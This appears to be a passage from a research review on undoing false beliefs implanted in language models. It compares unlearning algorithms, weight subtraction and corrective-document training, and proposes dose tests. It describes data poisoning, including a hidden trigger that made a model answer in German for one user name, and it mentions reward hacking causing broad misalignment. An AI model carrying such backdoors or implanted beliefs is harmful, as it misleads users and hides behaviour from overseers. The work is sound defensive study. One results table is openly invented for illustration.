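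Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each token of the false passage as a rejected answer. It minimises

(2/βT) · Σ log(1 + rᵢ^β), where rᵢ = P_θ(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / P_c(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

and β is a constant that the researcher chooses. Differentiating gives the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start the two models are identical, so r = 1 and w = 1, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight drops to 0.18 once a false token is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. NPO therefore makes each falsehood less probable and then mostly stops training on it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes NPO as designed to avoid the collapse into gibberish that is common with gradient ascent.

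### Which algorithms bring back the truth

The table shows the percentage of facts that each model got right. The clean model scored 65.8%.

| Unrelated true facts per false passage | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| 10 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 62.8 |
| 15 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
| 20 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 63.4 |
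| 25 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

NPO came within about three points of the clean model every time. Gradient ascent always made the corrupted model even less accurate, and the KL method usually did too.

Rezaei and colleagues also tracked individual facts. The table shows the results for the passages with 20 unrelated facts. The first three columns cover facts that the clean model answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong. The last column covers facts that both models answered correctly.

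| Algorithm | True answer restored | New wrong answer | False answer unchanged | Surviving true answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |

All three algorithms removed most of the false answers, but gradient ascent mainly replaced them with other wrong answers and rarely restored the true ones. It would still have scored nearly as well as NPO in an audit that looked only for the implanted falsehoods. Both methods lowered the probability of the false answers to about the clean model's level, but NPO moved that probability back to the true answers, while gradient ascent spread it over other plausible ones.

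Even NPO failed to restore about a quarter of the lost facts, yet the resulting model's total score was only 2.4 points below the clean model's. This is possible only if the resulting model also correctly answered some questions that the clean model had got wrong. A total score close to the clean model's is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two models are equivalent.

An unlearning algorithm can restore a true fact without training on it. In the cake example, the model gives 450 a probability of 0.90, 350 a probability of 0.06, and all other tokens a total of 0.04. Lowering log p for 450 raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable alternative gains most. If that alternative is the true answer, it becomes the model's top answer. NPO largely stops changing the weights once the falsehood is gone. Gradient ascent continues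 long after that, and the further the weights move, the less of the old knowledge is likely to survive. This explanation is an inference from the objectives. Rezaei and colleagues also attribute the difference between the two methods to their loss functions, but say that the specific causes need more study.

One of their findings supports the idea that unlearning can restore a true answer only if the model had already learned it. NPO tended to restore the kinds of facts that the clean model answered well, such as citizenship. It mostly failed on kinds that the clean model answered poorly, such as causes of death, where it more often replaced the false answer with another wrong one.

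### How far the RESTOR results generalise

Gradient ascent and the KL method failed partly because the passages also contained true facts. If a passage contains a false claim about a musician and correctly names the architect of the Sydney Opera House, the algorithm is trained to unlearn both. When Rezaei and colleagues unlearned with passages containing only the false facts, the KL method reached 58% to 61%, close to NPO, and gradient ascent reached 43% to 50%. NPO lost up to three points. With corruption passages written from different prompts, all three algorithms improved on the corrupted model, and NPO was still the best. For the least corrupted of these models, the scores were 49.2% before unlearning, 55.1% after gradient ascent, 58.4% after the KL method and 62.0% after NPO.

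NPO's advantage was smaller on Mistral 7B. Corruption lowered the model's score from 52.0% to 35.0%, and NPO raised it only to 42.5%, recovering less than half of the loss. The KL method did slightly better, reaching 44.9%, when it was given only the false facts.

None of the unlearning algorithms could repair more diffuse damage. The researchers took passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts, and replaced common names in them with those of five target people. In one altered passage, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau takes a break from music in 2010 and then releases a fourth album. Accuracy on questions about the five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and was between 28.4% and 32.4% after unlearning. For each question, these passages give no single false answer that unlearning could make less likely. SDF is somewhere between specific and diffuse damage, since it repeats one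 specific claim along with thousands of supporting details. Unlearning might remove the claim but leave some of the details.

RESTOR's corruption may also be shallower than an implanted belief. In one run, the false passages covered only 25 of the 50 people. The model's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 48.7% on questions about those 25, and from 65.0% to 50.3% on questions about the other 25. So most of the damage was a general disruption in how the model answered such questions. That may be easier to undo than a specific falsehood that the model keeps asserting under questioning, as many SDF models do.

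NPO's near-complete recovery in the original RESTOR study seems to depend on the model or the settings. *Revisiting the Past* later reran RESTOR with different software and two other models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO raised accuracy only from 44.3% to 48.5%, compared with 64.8% for the clean model. On OLMo-2-7B, it lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 34.7%. Gradient ascent did much worse than NPO on both models.

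Yang and Yeung also found that gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that trains on the texts tended to suppress only the wordings used in unlearning. They wrote new paraphrases of the invented facts to be removed, and compared each unlearned model's loss on the paraphrases with its loss on similar facts it had never learned. This test showed leftover knowledge in 77% to 87% of the models these methods produced. An unlearned cake model might likewise stop writing 450°F in recipes but still write it in a maintenance manual. Unlearned content can also return after finetuning on other data, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes.

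### Subtracting what the false documents taught

The method that did best in the repeat of RESTOR uses an old checkpoint without going back to it. *Revisiting the Past* calls it Model State Arithmetic. The researchers take a checkpoint with weights θ₀ from before the false documents, and finetune it on those documents to get weights θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ estimates what the documents teach a model. They then subtract a multiple of it from the current model:

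θ_unlearned = θ_current − a · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The number a sets how much to subtract. The current model largely keeps everything else it has learned, because the subtraction covers only the effect of the false documents.

On Llama, this raised accuracy from 44.3% to 64.0%, nearly the clean model's 64.8%. On OLMo, accuracy reached 47.8%, compared with 49.8% for the clean model. Using an older OLMo checkpoint, from about 3.5 trillion training tokens earlier, still gave 45.7%.

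The old checkpoint is essential. When the researchers computed the difference by finetuning the corrupted model on the false documents, Llama's accuracy stayed at 44.5%, probably because the model had already learned most of what the documents could teach it, so the difference didn't capture their effect well.

Other work suggests that such differences can transfer an SDF belief from one checkpoint to another. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on the original pretrained version of Qwen3-14B and added them to the finished chat model. For five invented claims, this implanted the beliefs nearly as strongly as training the chat model directly (82 versus 93). They didn't test whether subtraction would remove an SDF belief as cleanly, but it looks like the most promising option for someone who has both the false documents and an old checkpoint.

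### What each option requires

| Option | True facts | False documents | Earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the adapter or restore a saved copy | Not needed | Not needed | The adapter file or the copy |
| Train on neutral text | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Train on true documents | Needed for every false claim | Useful for finding the claims | Not needed |
| Unlearn with NPO | Needed for some claims, to tune and check | Needed | Not needed |
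| Subtract the documents' effect | Needed for some claims, to tune and check | Needed | Any checkpoint from before the documents |

Training on true documents requires the most knowledge, because the practitioner has to know what the model wrongly believes, and what is true instead, for each part of the false story. For the cake model, that includes the frozen butter and the vinegar. If the falsehoods came from a large web crawl, there may be no list of them.

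Unlearning seems to avoid this problem only in part. The algorithms in RESTOR used no true facts about the 50 people, but the researchers chose the settings by checking accuracy on 100 facts whose answers they knew. The settings matter a great deal because too little unlearning leaves the falsehood in place and too much destroys related true knowledge. Someone with no true answers could not tell which had happened.

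Corrective training is the simpler choice for someone who knows the truth, and its effect on direct answers has been more consistent than NPO's. But no direct comparison supports this ranking. Tian and Rizoiu did not try unlearning, and Rezaei and colleagues deliberately left out true facts about the affected people.

The choice is clearer when a false belief concerns an event after the model's training cutoff, because only true documents can teach the model what happened. This holds even if unlearning or subtraction has already removed the false belief.

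## How much corrective text is needed, and what it should contain

The amount of text needed to implant a belief gives a first estimate of the amount needed to remove it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a claim (0.25, 1, 5 or 20 million tokens, at about 500 tokens per document). Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, answers to open and multiple-choice questions showed that models firmly believed subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff. Egregious claims took more documents, and belief in them kept growing up to 40,000.

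Some later work falls in the middle of this range. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses 10,000 documents per fact, each seen once. It also describes a variant with only 200 to 500 documents per fact, where the prompt must also state the fact. Models trained on the smaller sets gave up the belief more easily when someone argued with them over several turns.

How much text a claim needs depends on the probability the model assigned it beforehand. The original model's log probability for the false option is a better guide to this than its 1-to-10 rating of the claim's plausibility, which predicted successful implantation much less well.

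### Correction doses in the capital experiments

Tian and Rizoiu corrected false capitals with far less text. Each correction update used four sequences of 256 tokens, and they first measured the results after 512 updates, or about 524,000 tokens. By then, the models that had learned false capitals alongside true ones preferred the true capital in all 165 comparisons. That averages at most 48,000 tokens for each of the 11 capitals, and less if some of the text was about other countries.

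This calculation depends on batch size. The earlier false training used batches of 32 sentences, each 8 to 20 tokens long, so each update covered only about 250 to 650 tokens. The models saw 1,000 false sentences about each capital three times, for a total of 24,000 to 60,000 tokens per capital. Correction had therefore worked on direct comparisons by the time it had used about as much text as the false training. It may have worked much sooner, but the researchers took no earlier measurement.

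In an experiment that used less corrective text, Gemma-2-9B answered all 48 factual prompts correctly, four for each of 12 countries, after 32 presentations of each true capital. The Gemma models in these experiments had learned the false capitals from 128 sentences each. If the true sentences were about as long as those in the Qwen experiments, 32 of them would be about as long as one SDF document.

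| Experiment | Purpose | Text per fact | Effect on direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, mainly Llama 70B | Implanting | 1 to 5 million tokens | Belief usually emerges |
| Tian and Rizoiu, Qwen 1.5B | Implanting | 24,000 to 60,000 tokens | False capital preferred every time |
| Tian and Rizoiu, Qwen 1.5B | Correcting | At most 48,000 tokens | True capital preferred in 165 of 165 comparisons |
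| Tian and Rizoiu, Gemma 9B | Correcting | 32 short sentences | 48 of 48 prompts answered correctly |

These amounts of corrective text don't transfer directly to SDF. Almost every token of "The capital of France is Paris" is about the fact, while most of an SDF document's 500 tokens are setting and detail. A false capital is also a single wrong association, and the tests for it are short completions much like the training sentences. The cake claim, by contrast, has several parts, and the model uses them in code, safety advice and budgets.

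Tian and Rizoiu also updated all the weights of the Qwen model, whereas SDF researchers usually train an adapter on a much larger model. Slocum and colleagues found that after one pass through 40,000 documents, a rank-1 adapter implanted beliefs much less well than a rank-64 adapter, but it did well after ten passes. So the same number of tokens can have very different effects, depending on how much of the model the training can change.

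The ratio of corrective text to false text may transfer to other setups better than the token counts. It was about a quarter for Gemma and at most about one for Qwen. At these ratios, a cake model that learned its claim from 20 million tokens would need 5 to 20 million corrective tokens to fix its direct answers. This is a rough guess from two small experiments, and it may be too high because neither looked for the smallest amount that works.

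Le-Cascarino's project is more relevant because it reverses an SDF belief. It uses 34 questions, and reports insertion results by the claim's theme and reversal results by framing style. Each question is worth about 3 percentage points, so the test can detect a large difference between the two phases but not a small one.

### Is the truth cheaper to teach?

Correction probably needs less text than implantation. Pretraining included a great many recipes that use 350°F, and implantation has to overcome that training while correction works with it. Claims are also easier to implant when the model already assigns them a higher probability, and the original model assigns 350°F a much higher probability than 450°F.

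The argument assumes that the old knowledge survives implantation in a form that a little training can bring back. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) provide some support for this in *Layer of Truth*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on true and false versions of 52 simple facts, written in the styles of encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic papers. In one false version, the fastest animal is the tiger instead of the cheetah. They estimated which answer the model's activations favoured at each layer. After training on only false text, a 36-layer model still favoured "cheetah" until around layer 26 and switched to "tiger" only near the end.

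If implantation mostly changes the last layers, a correction has less to repair. But the cheetah fact was an unusually clear case. Averaged over all 52 facts, the same model's middle layers were close to neutral, and only the final layers strongly favoured one answer, the false one. Common, concrete facts also shifted more than specialised ones, which fits the argument poorly because pretraining should have supported the common facts best.

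Any advantage also has to come from earlier training, because truth doesn't seem to have one of its own. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gave to all the solutions the experiment could have generated:

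share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%. When one consistent false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the scores were between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. So the models favoured the truth over scattered mistakes but not over a coherent alternative. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where the truth scored 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

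SDF documents are designed to be coherent, so the corrective documents for the cake claim can't be expected to be more consistent than the false ones. Their only advantage is whatever the model retains from the recipes in its pretraining data.

Pretraining teaches a model nothing about events after its training cutoff, so teaching it what happened is much like implanting a surprising claim, with a false belief already in place. It seems safest to assume this takes at least the 1 to 5 million tokens that implantation usually needs.

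### Mixing true and false text

Churina and colleagues also varied the proportion of false text, training each model for about 12,000 steps on a mixture of true and false versions of the facts.

| False share of the text | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90%. Usually, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. With equal amounts of true and false text, that leaves about 40% true answers and 30% false ones, so the models' earlier knowledge may have given the truth a modest advantage.

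The advantage looks smaller in other measurements. With equal amounts of true and false text, the final layer of the three-billion-parameter model slightly favored the false answer on average. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with nearly equal numbers of true and false sentences, the margins of Qwen2.5-0.5B also ended close to zero. When they raised the number of false sentences from 500 to 1,000 per capital, the model preferred the false capital in all 33 cases. Roughly equal amounts of true and false text seem to leave a small model with almost no preference for either answer.

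Corrective training comes after the false text instead of alongside it. This probably helps, because later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training, so the corrective corpus may not need to be larger than the false one. The ratio of true to false text still matters if the later text repeats the falsehood, as a new web crawl might. In the mixtures with one false text in ten, up to 9% of answers were false.

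The models in *Layer of Truth* often kept a stable preference for a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly. In training on purely false text, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this with about 100,000 tokens, but its stated 1,024 tokens per step gives about a million, or 20,000 per fact. If correction is also abrupt, an amount of corrective text that appears to do nothing may be only slightly too small.

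Too much narrow training can also damage a model. After 100 to 300 steps, the models could give fluent explanations for their false answers, such as that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations often broke down into repetition. Nobody has shown that a large corpus of true baking documents would cause the same damage, but the possibility is a reason to keep ordinary web pages in the mixture and to test the model's general writing at each dose.

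### What the documents should contain

All the direct evidence on document quality comes from experiments on implanting beliefs. Applying it to correction is an inference, but it seems reasonable because both kinds of training use the same objective.

Consistency and directness matter most. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, which were vague, sometimes contradicted the universe context and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model revise the documents to improve one quality at a time. The revised documents implanted the belief much more strongly when they agreed better with the universe context or stated its content more clearly. Making them more realistic made much less difference. A corrective corpus should therefore say plainly that cakes bake at 350°F and give no other temperature for the same kind of cake.

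The corrective text should take the form of documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the same amount of plain explanatory text produced weaker belief. Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents, as long as the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's turns. Rewriting technical language in everyday words somewhat weakened belief, mainly on the test that compares full descriptions of both worlds. The cause is unclear, because that test itself uses technical language and the rewriting also made many documents more generic. The apparent authority of the sources made no clear difference, so there is little reason to attribute 350°F to famous chefs.

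Variety in the corrective documents is likely to matter mainly for indirect tests, as it did in implantation. The corpus should therefore include equipment manuals, safety training and oven software as well as recipes.

Repeating a small corpus can partly replace writing a large one. Slocum and colleagues reduced the number of different documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. This did not weaken belief in the more plausible claims. For the claim about "ignore below" comments in code, belief on open questions dropped from 80% to 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 once. The correct oven temperature was highly plausible to the original model, so a small corpus may be enough to restore the direct answer.

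The corpus also needs to cover each part of the false story. Tian and Rizoiu separated two errors in the bushfire posts, the inflated number of people and the claim that police had arrested them for arson. They trained models on passages that gave the number as either 24 or 183 and described the people as either charged over fires allegedly lit deliberately or arrested for arson.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
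|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the models clearly learned the two errors separately. Correcting only the number would therefore probably leave the false claim about the arrests in place. In the cake corpus, each false detail needs its own true counterpart, such as softened butter and a teaspoon or two of vanilla.

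### When clean examples strengthen the false ones

Adding accurate text to a corpus doesn't always weaken the false text in it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-8B model a hidden instruction to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a user named Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users or for no named user, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it didn't.

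They suggest that the ordinary lists work by contrast. In the first set, the number task and the name always occur together, and training attributes the German influence to the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simple regression model predicts the strength of the hidden behaviour as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

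where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for clean examples of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000 matching ones.

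The effect depends on a feature that marks the poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, no model answered in German. Replacing the ordinary lists with general instructions also removed the effect in this experiment, though a little of it remained in another.

These experiments taught models traits rather than facts, and the poisoned examples mostly had little effect on their own, whereas SDF documents can implant beliefs by themselves. Another experiment by the same researchers is a closer parallel to SDF. Training on risky financial advice made a model misbehave on every kind of prompt. When they marked the bad advice with a trigger and mixed in general instruction data, the clean data confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger but did not remove it.

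Something similar could happen to the cake model, because its false documents all begin with the same tag. Training on a mix of these and untagged true documents might teach the model to answer 350°F in general and 450°F after the tag. Ordinary tests would miss this. Training on only the true documents afterward should reduce the risk, but nobody has tested whether that eliminates it.

An easy precaution is to give the corrective documents the same tag, lengths and document types as the false ones, so that only the content differs. Clarke and colleagues also propose standardising features that identify a source, but they have not tested this. Evaluators should then ask the corrected model the direct questions both with and without the tag.

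### A dose ladder for the cake claim

Since the known doses differ so much, it makes sense to try several. Using the four implantation doses from Slocum and colleagues would make the results easy to compare with the amount of text needed to implant the same kind of claim.

| Corrective text | Documents | Updates, at 8 documents each | Approximate cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million tokens | 500 | 63 | $1 |
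| 1 million | 2,000 | 250 | $4 |
| 5 million | 10,000 | 1,250 | $20 |
| 20 million | 40,000 | 5,000 | $80 |

Slocum and colleagues paid $80 for 40,000 documents, and fewer documents would cost proportionally less. Adding an equal number of web pages, as they did, doubles the number of training updates. At these prices, the reason to use fewer documents is to limit side effects. In their experiments, cutting the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000 strongly reduced how often the models brought up the implanted subject unnecessarily. Training a model on 40,000 corrective documents about baking at 350°F may well cause the same problem.

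It makes sense to write all 40,000 documents first and draw the smaller sets from them at random, so that each set has a similar mix of document types. Each dose should have its own training run, starting from the implanted model. A checkpoint from partway through the longest run is a poor substitute, because many schedules lower the learning rate during a run and the checkpoint would have had only the early part. The clean twin should get the same doses, and at least the chosen dose should have matching replay runs to complete the four-arm design. Three runs per dose would give some idea of the variation between runs.

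The stopping rule has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. A reasonable version is:

1. A dose passes a test if the corrected model's share of true answers, out of all its answers, differs from the corrected clean twin's by no more than two clean models differ from each other.
2. Choose the smallest dose that passes both the direct and the indirect tests, provided that the next dose up passes too. If only the largest dose passes, repeat it with new random seeds.
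3. If a dose fails, try the next one, even if the last increase made no difference, because the change may be abrupt.
4. If the clean twin's own scores start to fall, stop, because the corrective text is doing damage.
5. If 20 million tokens still fail, change the documents or the method instead of adding more of the same.

The upper limit is partly a matter of judgement, but there is evidence that even a very large corpus can fall short. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, to teach Llama-3.3-70B that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) is compatible with good behaviour. The aim was to keep the model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack, but ten times the usual amount of SDF text did not prevent this. The belief was about values as well as facts, so it is only loosely comparable to a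 belief about oven temperatures.

These invented figures show how the ladder might turn out for the cake model. Each is a percentage of true answers, and clean models differ from one another by up to 3 points. The clean twin scores 98 on the direct test at every dose.

| Corrective text | Direct test | Indirect tests | Indirect tests, clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million tokens | 81 | 22 | 90 |
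| 1 million | 97 | 48 | 91 |
| 5 million | 98 | 76 | 90 |
| 20 million | 98 | 78 | 90 |

Someone who looked only at direct answers would stop at 1 million tokens, when fewer than half of the indirect answers are true. The indirect score is much higher at 5 million tokens but hardly changes between there and the final dose of 20 million. More documents of the same kind are therefore unlikely to close the remaining 12-point gap. It would be better to find out which tasks still go wrong, perhaps the maintenance budgets, and write documents about the facts those tasks depend on. Further testing would then need new tasks, because the old ones would resemble the training text.

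## Testing decisions and indirect reasoning after the answer is corrected

A corrected model can state a fact correctly when asked and still make wrong decisions that depend on it. The most detailed test of this is *Guess the Capital*, a card game Tian and Rizoiu built for their experiments on false capitals. A fixed program makes every decision in the game, so two models can only score differently if they answer the program's questions differently.

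### How the game works

Each game is about one country. The board has eight cards, each naming a city: the true capital, the false capital from the training text, and six other capitals, in random order. The model never sees the board. It answers seven questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. For each card, the program works out what the seven answers would be if that city were the capital, then picks the card whose answers best match the model's. Picking at random would find the true capital 12.5% of the time.

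Here is an invented board for France, with Berlin as the false capital. Each row shows the answers that would be right if the city in that row were the capital.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berlin | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Madrid | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
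| Lima | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cairo | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tokyo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Oslo | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Question 1 therefore asks whether the capital of France is one of Madrid, Rome, Cairo and Paris. The rows come from an error-correcting code in which any two rows differ in exactly four places. If the model gets only question 5 wrong, its answers differ from the Paris row in one place and from every other row in at least three, so the program still picks Paris.

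Two wrong answers always produce a three-way tie. If the model gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, its answers differ in two places from each of the rows for Paris, Berlin and Tokyo, and the program breaks the tie by how confidently the model gave each answer. A model that answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin can therefore end up with Tokyo, which it never learned to connect with France.

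Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different right answers for Paris and Berlin. The other three have the same right answer for both cities, because their groups contain both (questions 3 and 7) or neither (question 4). A model that firmly believed the answer was Berlin would get these three right.

The model doesn't write its answers. For a group of cities S, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" as the next words:

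ℓ(S) = log P(true | S) − log P(false | S)

Some models lean toward "true" whatever the question is. To cancel this, the researchers also ask about the other four cities, Sᶜ, and calculate

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(Sᶜ)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The answer counts as yes if p is at least 0.5. If ℓ(S) is 3 and ℓ(Sᶜ) is 1, the model favours "true" for both groups, which cannot both contain the capital. But it favours S more strongly, so p is 0.73 and the answer is yes.

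### Correcting models whose true capitals had been replaced

In the main correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on text that gave 11 countries one another's capitals and contained no true statements about those capitals. The clean origin was trained on the same text with the true capitals. Each origin then received 2,048 updates, about 2.1 million tokens, of either corrective training or background replay. Each of the three runs used its own 11 countries and 25 boards per country, for a total of 825 boards per arm.

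Before correction, the implanted models picked the true capital on 81.1% to 93.5% of the game's boards, depending on the run, although every statement about it in their recent training had been false. After correction, they preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game fell to between 6.5% and 17.1%, with an average of 10.8%, slightly worse than random picking. The clean models averaged 88.4% in the game after the same corrective training.

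The collapse came with the correction, but only in models that had learned the false capitals first. Relative to replay, the drop after correction was 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 percentage points larger in these models than in models that had not learned them, across the three runs.

In the run with the contrast of −27.3, the corrected implanted model scored at most 17.1%, like the others, so this run must differ mainly in what replay did. The published ranges imply that replay reduced the implanted model's accuracy from at least 81% to at most 62%, so even training that never mentioned the affected capitals did substantial harm in this run. Implantation seems to have left the model's play accurate but easily damaged by further training.

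### Which answers went wrong

The corrected implanted models chose wrongly on about 736 of the 825 boards. On 696 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct probe and still lost the game. The models chose the false capital on only 25 boards, about 3%, compared with about 103 expected from random picking. If a false belief were driving these decisions, the models should have chosen the false capital often.

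Their answers to the seven questions contained almost no information about the capital. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. On questions with the same right answer for both capitals, they were correct 39.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the corrected clean models were correct 86.1% of the time.

The models were right about half the time overall, but only 39.1% of the time on the three in seven questions that have the same right answer for both capitals. They must therefore have got about 59% of the other questions right. Tian and Rizoiu do not discuss this difference. A model would score like this if it tended to reject any group that contained the false capital and if the true capital had little effect on its answers.

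On the board above, a model that always rejected groups with Berlin and accepted all others would get questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 right and questions 3, 4 and 7 wrong. Its answers would be as far as possible from the Berlin row, and the seven other cards would tie, so it would almost never choose Berlin and would choose Paris about one time in seven.

The corrected models showed a weaker version of this behaviour. Based on the published rates, they answered "true" roughly 20 percentage points less often when the group contained the false capital, while the presence of the true capital changed the rate by only about one point. These figures are based on averages over three runs, so the pattern needs checking against the individual answers. If it holds, correction did affect how the models played the game, but mainly by making them reject the false city. Rejecting Berlin is enough to choose Paris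 when those are the only two options, but not to find Paris among eight cards.

### A surviving belief or a damaged ability to use the fact

The evidence in the replacement study makes it more likely that the models lost some of their ability to use what they knew about the capital than that the false belief survived correction and kept influencing their decisions. A surviving belief that the capital was Berlin would not make a model avoid Berlin, or fail questions that someone with that belief would answer correctly.

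Other research suggests that facts learned by finetuning are often hard for a model to use, even when they are true. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts from biomedicine, such as which gene is expressed in an embryo and which drug targets that gene. The model recalled 99.8% of the facts but answered only 7.8% of the questions that required chaining two of them. When the researchers copied the model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, accuracy rose to 44.0% with the best choice of layers. Much of the missing information was therefore already in the model, but at the wrong layer for the calculation.

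The form of the training text also matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of fictional countries with sentences like those in the correction experiments. The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training made no difference. Another copy, which had first seen other countries' capitals in five forms, such as questions and dialogues, completed the list prompt correctly 97.7% of the time, even though that prompt was not one of the five forms. Corrective documents that include questions, lists and conversations might partly avoid this problem, even if only some of the facts appear in every form.

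These studies help explain why corrective sentences did not improve play in the card game, but not why the implanted models got worse at a game they had been playing well. This decline suggests that correction interfered with knowledge from pretraining that the models could still use after implantation.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers a possible reason for the good performance before correction. Models finetuned to learn that a person had become a citizen of a new country could name that country. But when asked for the head of state of the person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 54% on the same kind of question about their original facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations for "that person's country" were still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of the questions, even near the end of the layers where the model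 uses them. Replacing these activations with those for the new country roughly doubled the accuracy.

If false capitals are learned in the same way, a model may answer Berlin while the layers that matter for the game still represent Paris. An implanted belief about cake could also affect the model's reasoning about budgets and safety, because varied documents spread it there. A corrected cake model might then answer 350°F but still use 450°F in its reasoning. Shi's results make it plausible in general that a false belief survives correction, though this explanation fits the collapsed capital models poorly.

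The lost ability may also be recoverable. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) found that learning new facts can push a model's representations of old facts in a shared direction, which hides the old facts without erasing them. In one experiment, a model's recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly returned as training continued on the new facts alone. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored many of the old facts. Nobody has tried this on the corrected capital models. If it restored their play, that would be strong evidence that they had kept their knowledge of the capitals.

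Any explanation must also account for the clean models, which played well after the same corrective training, probably because they had little to learn. A clean model already gives Paris a high probability, so the true sentences hardly change its weights, whereas an implanted model has to change much more. Comparing the two therefore does not separate the effect of having held a false belief from the effect of having more to learn. A useful extra control would be a clean model that learned the same number of unfamiliar true facts. If its performance on a game using those facts also collapsed, the falsehood itself would matter less than the amount the model had to learn.

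### Questions that a false belief would get right

The questions with the same right answer for Paris and Berlin were especially informative, because belief in Berlin alone can't explain a wrong answer to them. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) found a similar problem when correcting a misunderstanding in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n", then had it write tasks and train on its own solutions, keeping only those that matched an answer key from a model without the misunderstanding. On tasks where the misunderstanding gives a wrong answer, the rate of true answers rose from 3–5% to 23–58% after three rounds.

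But the corrected models also acquired a new error. When the limit wasn't in the list, they increasingly counted the nearest number above it. For example, two numbers in the list 3, 5, 9 are at most 7, and the old misreading also gives two because 7 is not in the list, but the new error gives three. By the third round, 18% to 38% of answers to such questions were too high. The training tasks almost never included lists without the limit, so they didn't rule this error out. A test that used only lists containing the limit would have shown that the correction worked but missed the new error.

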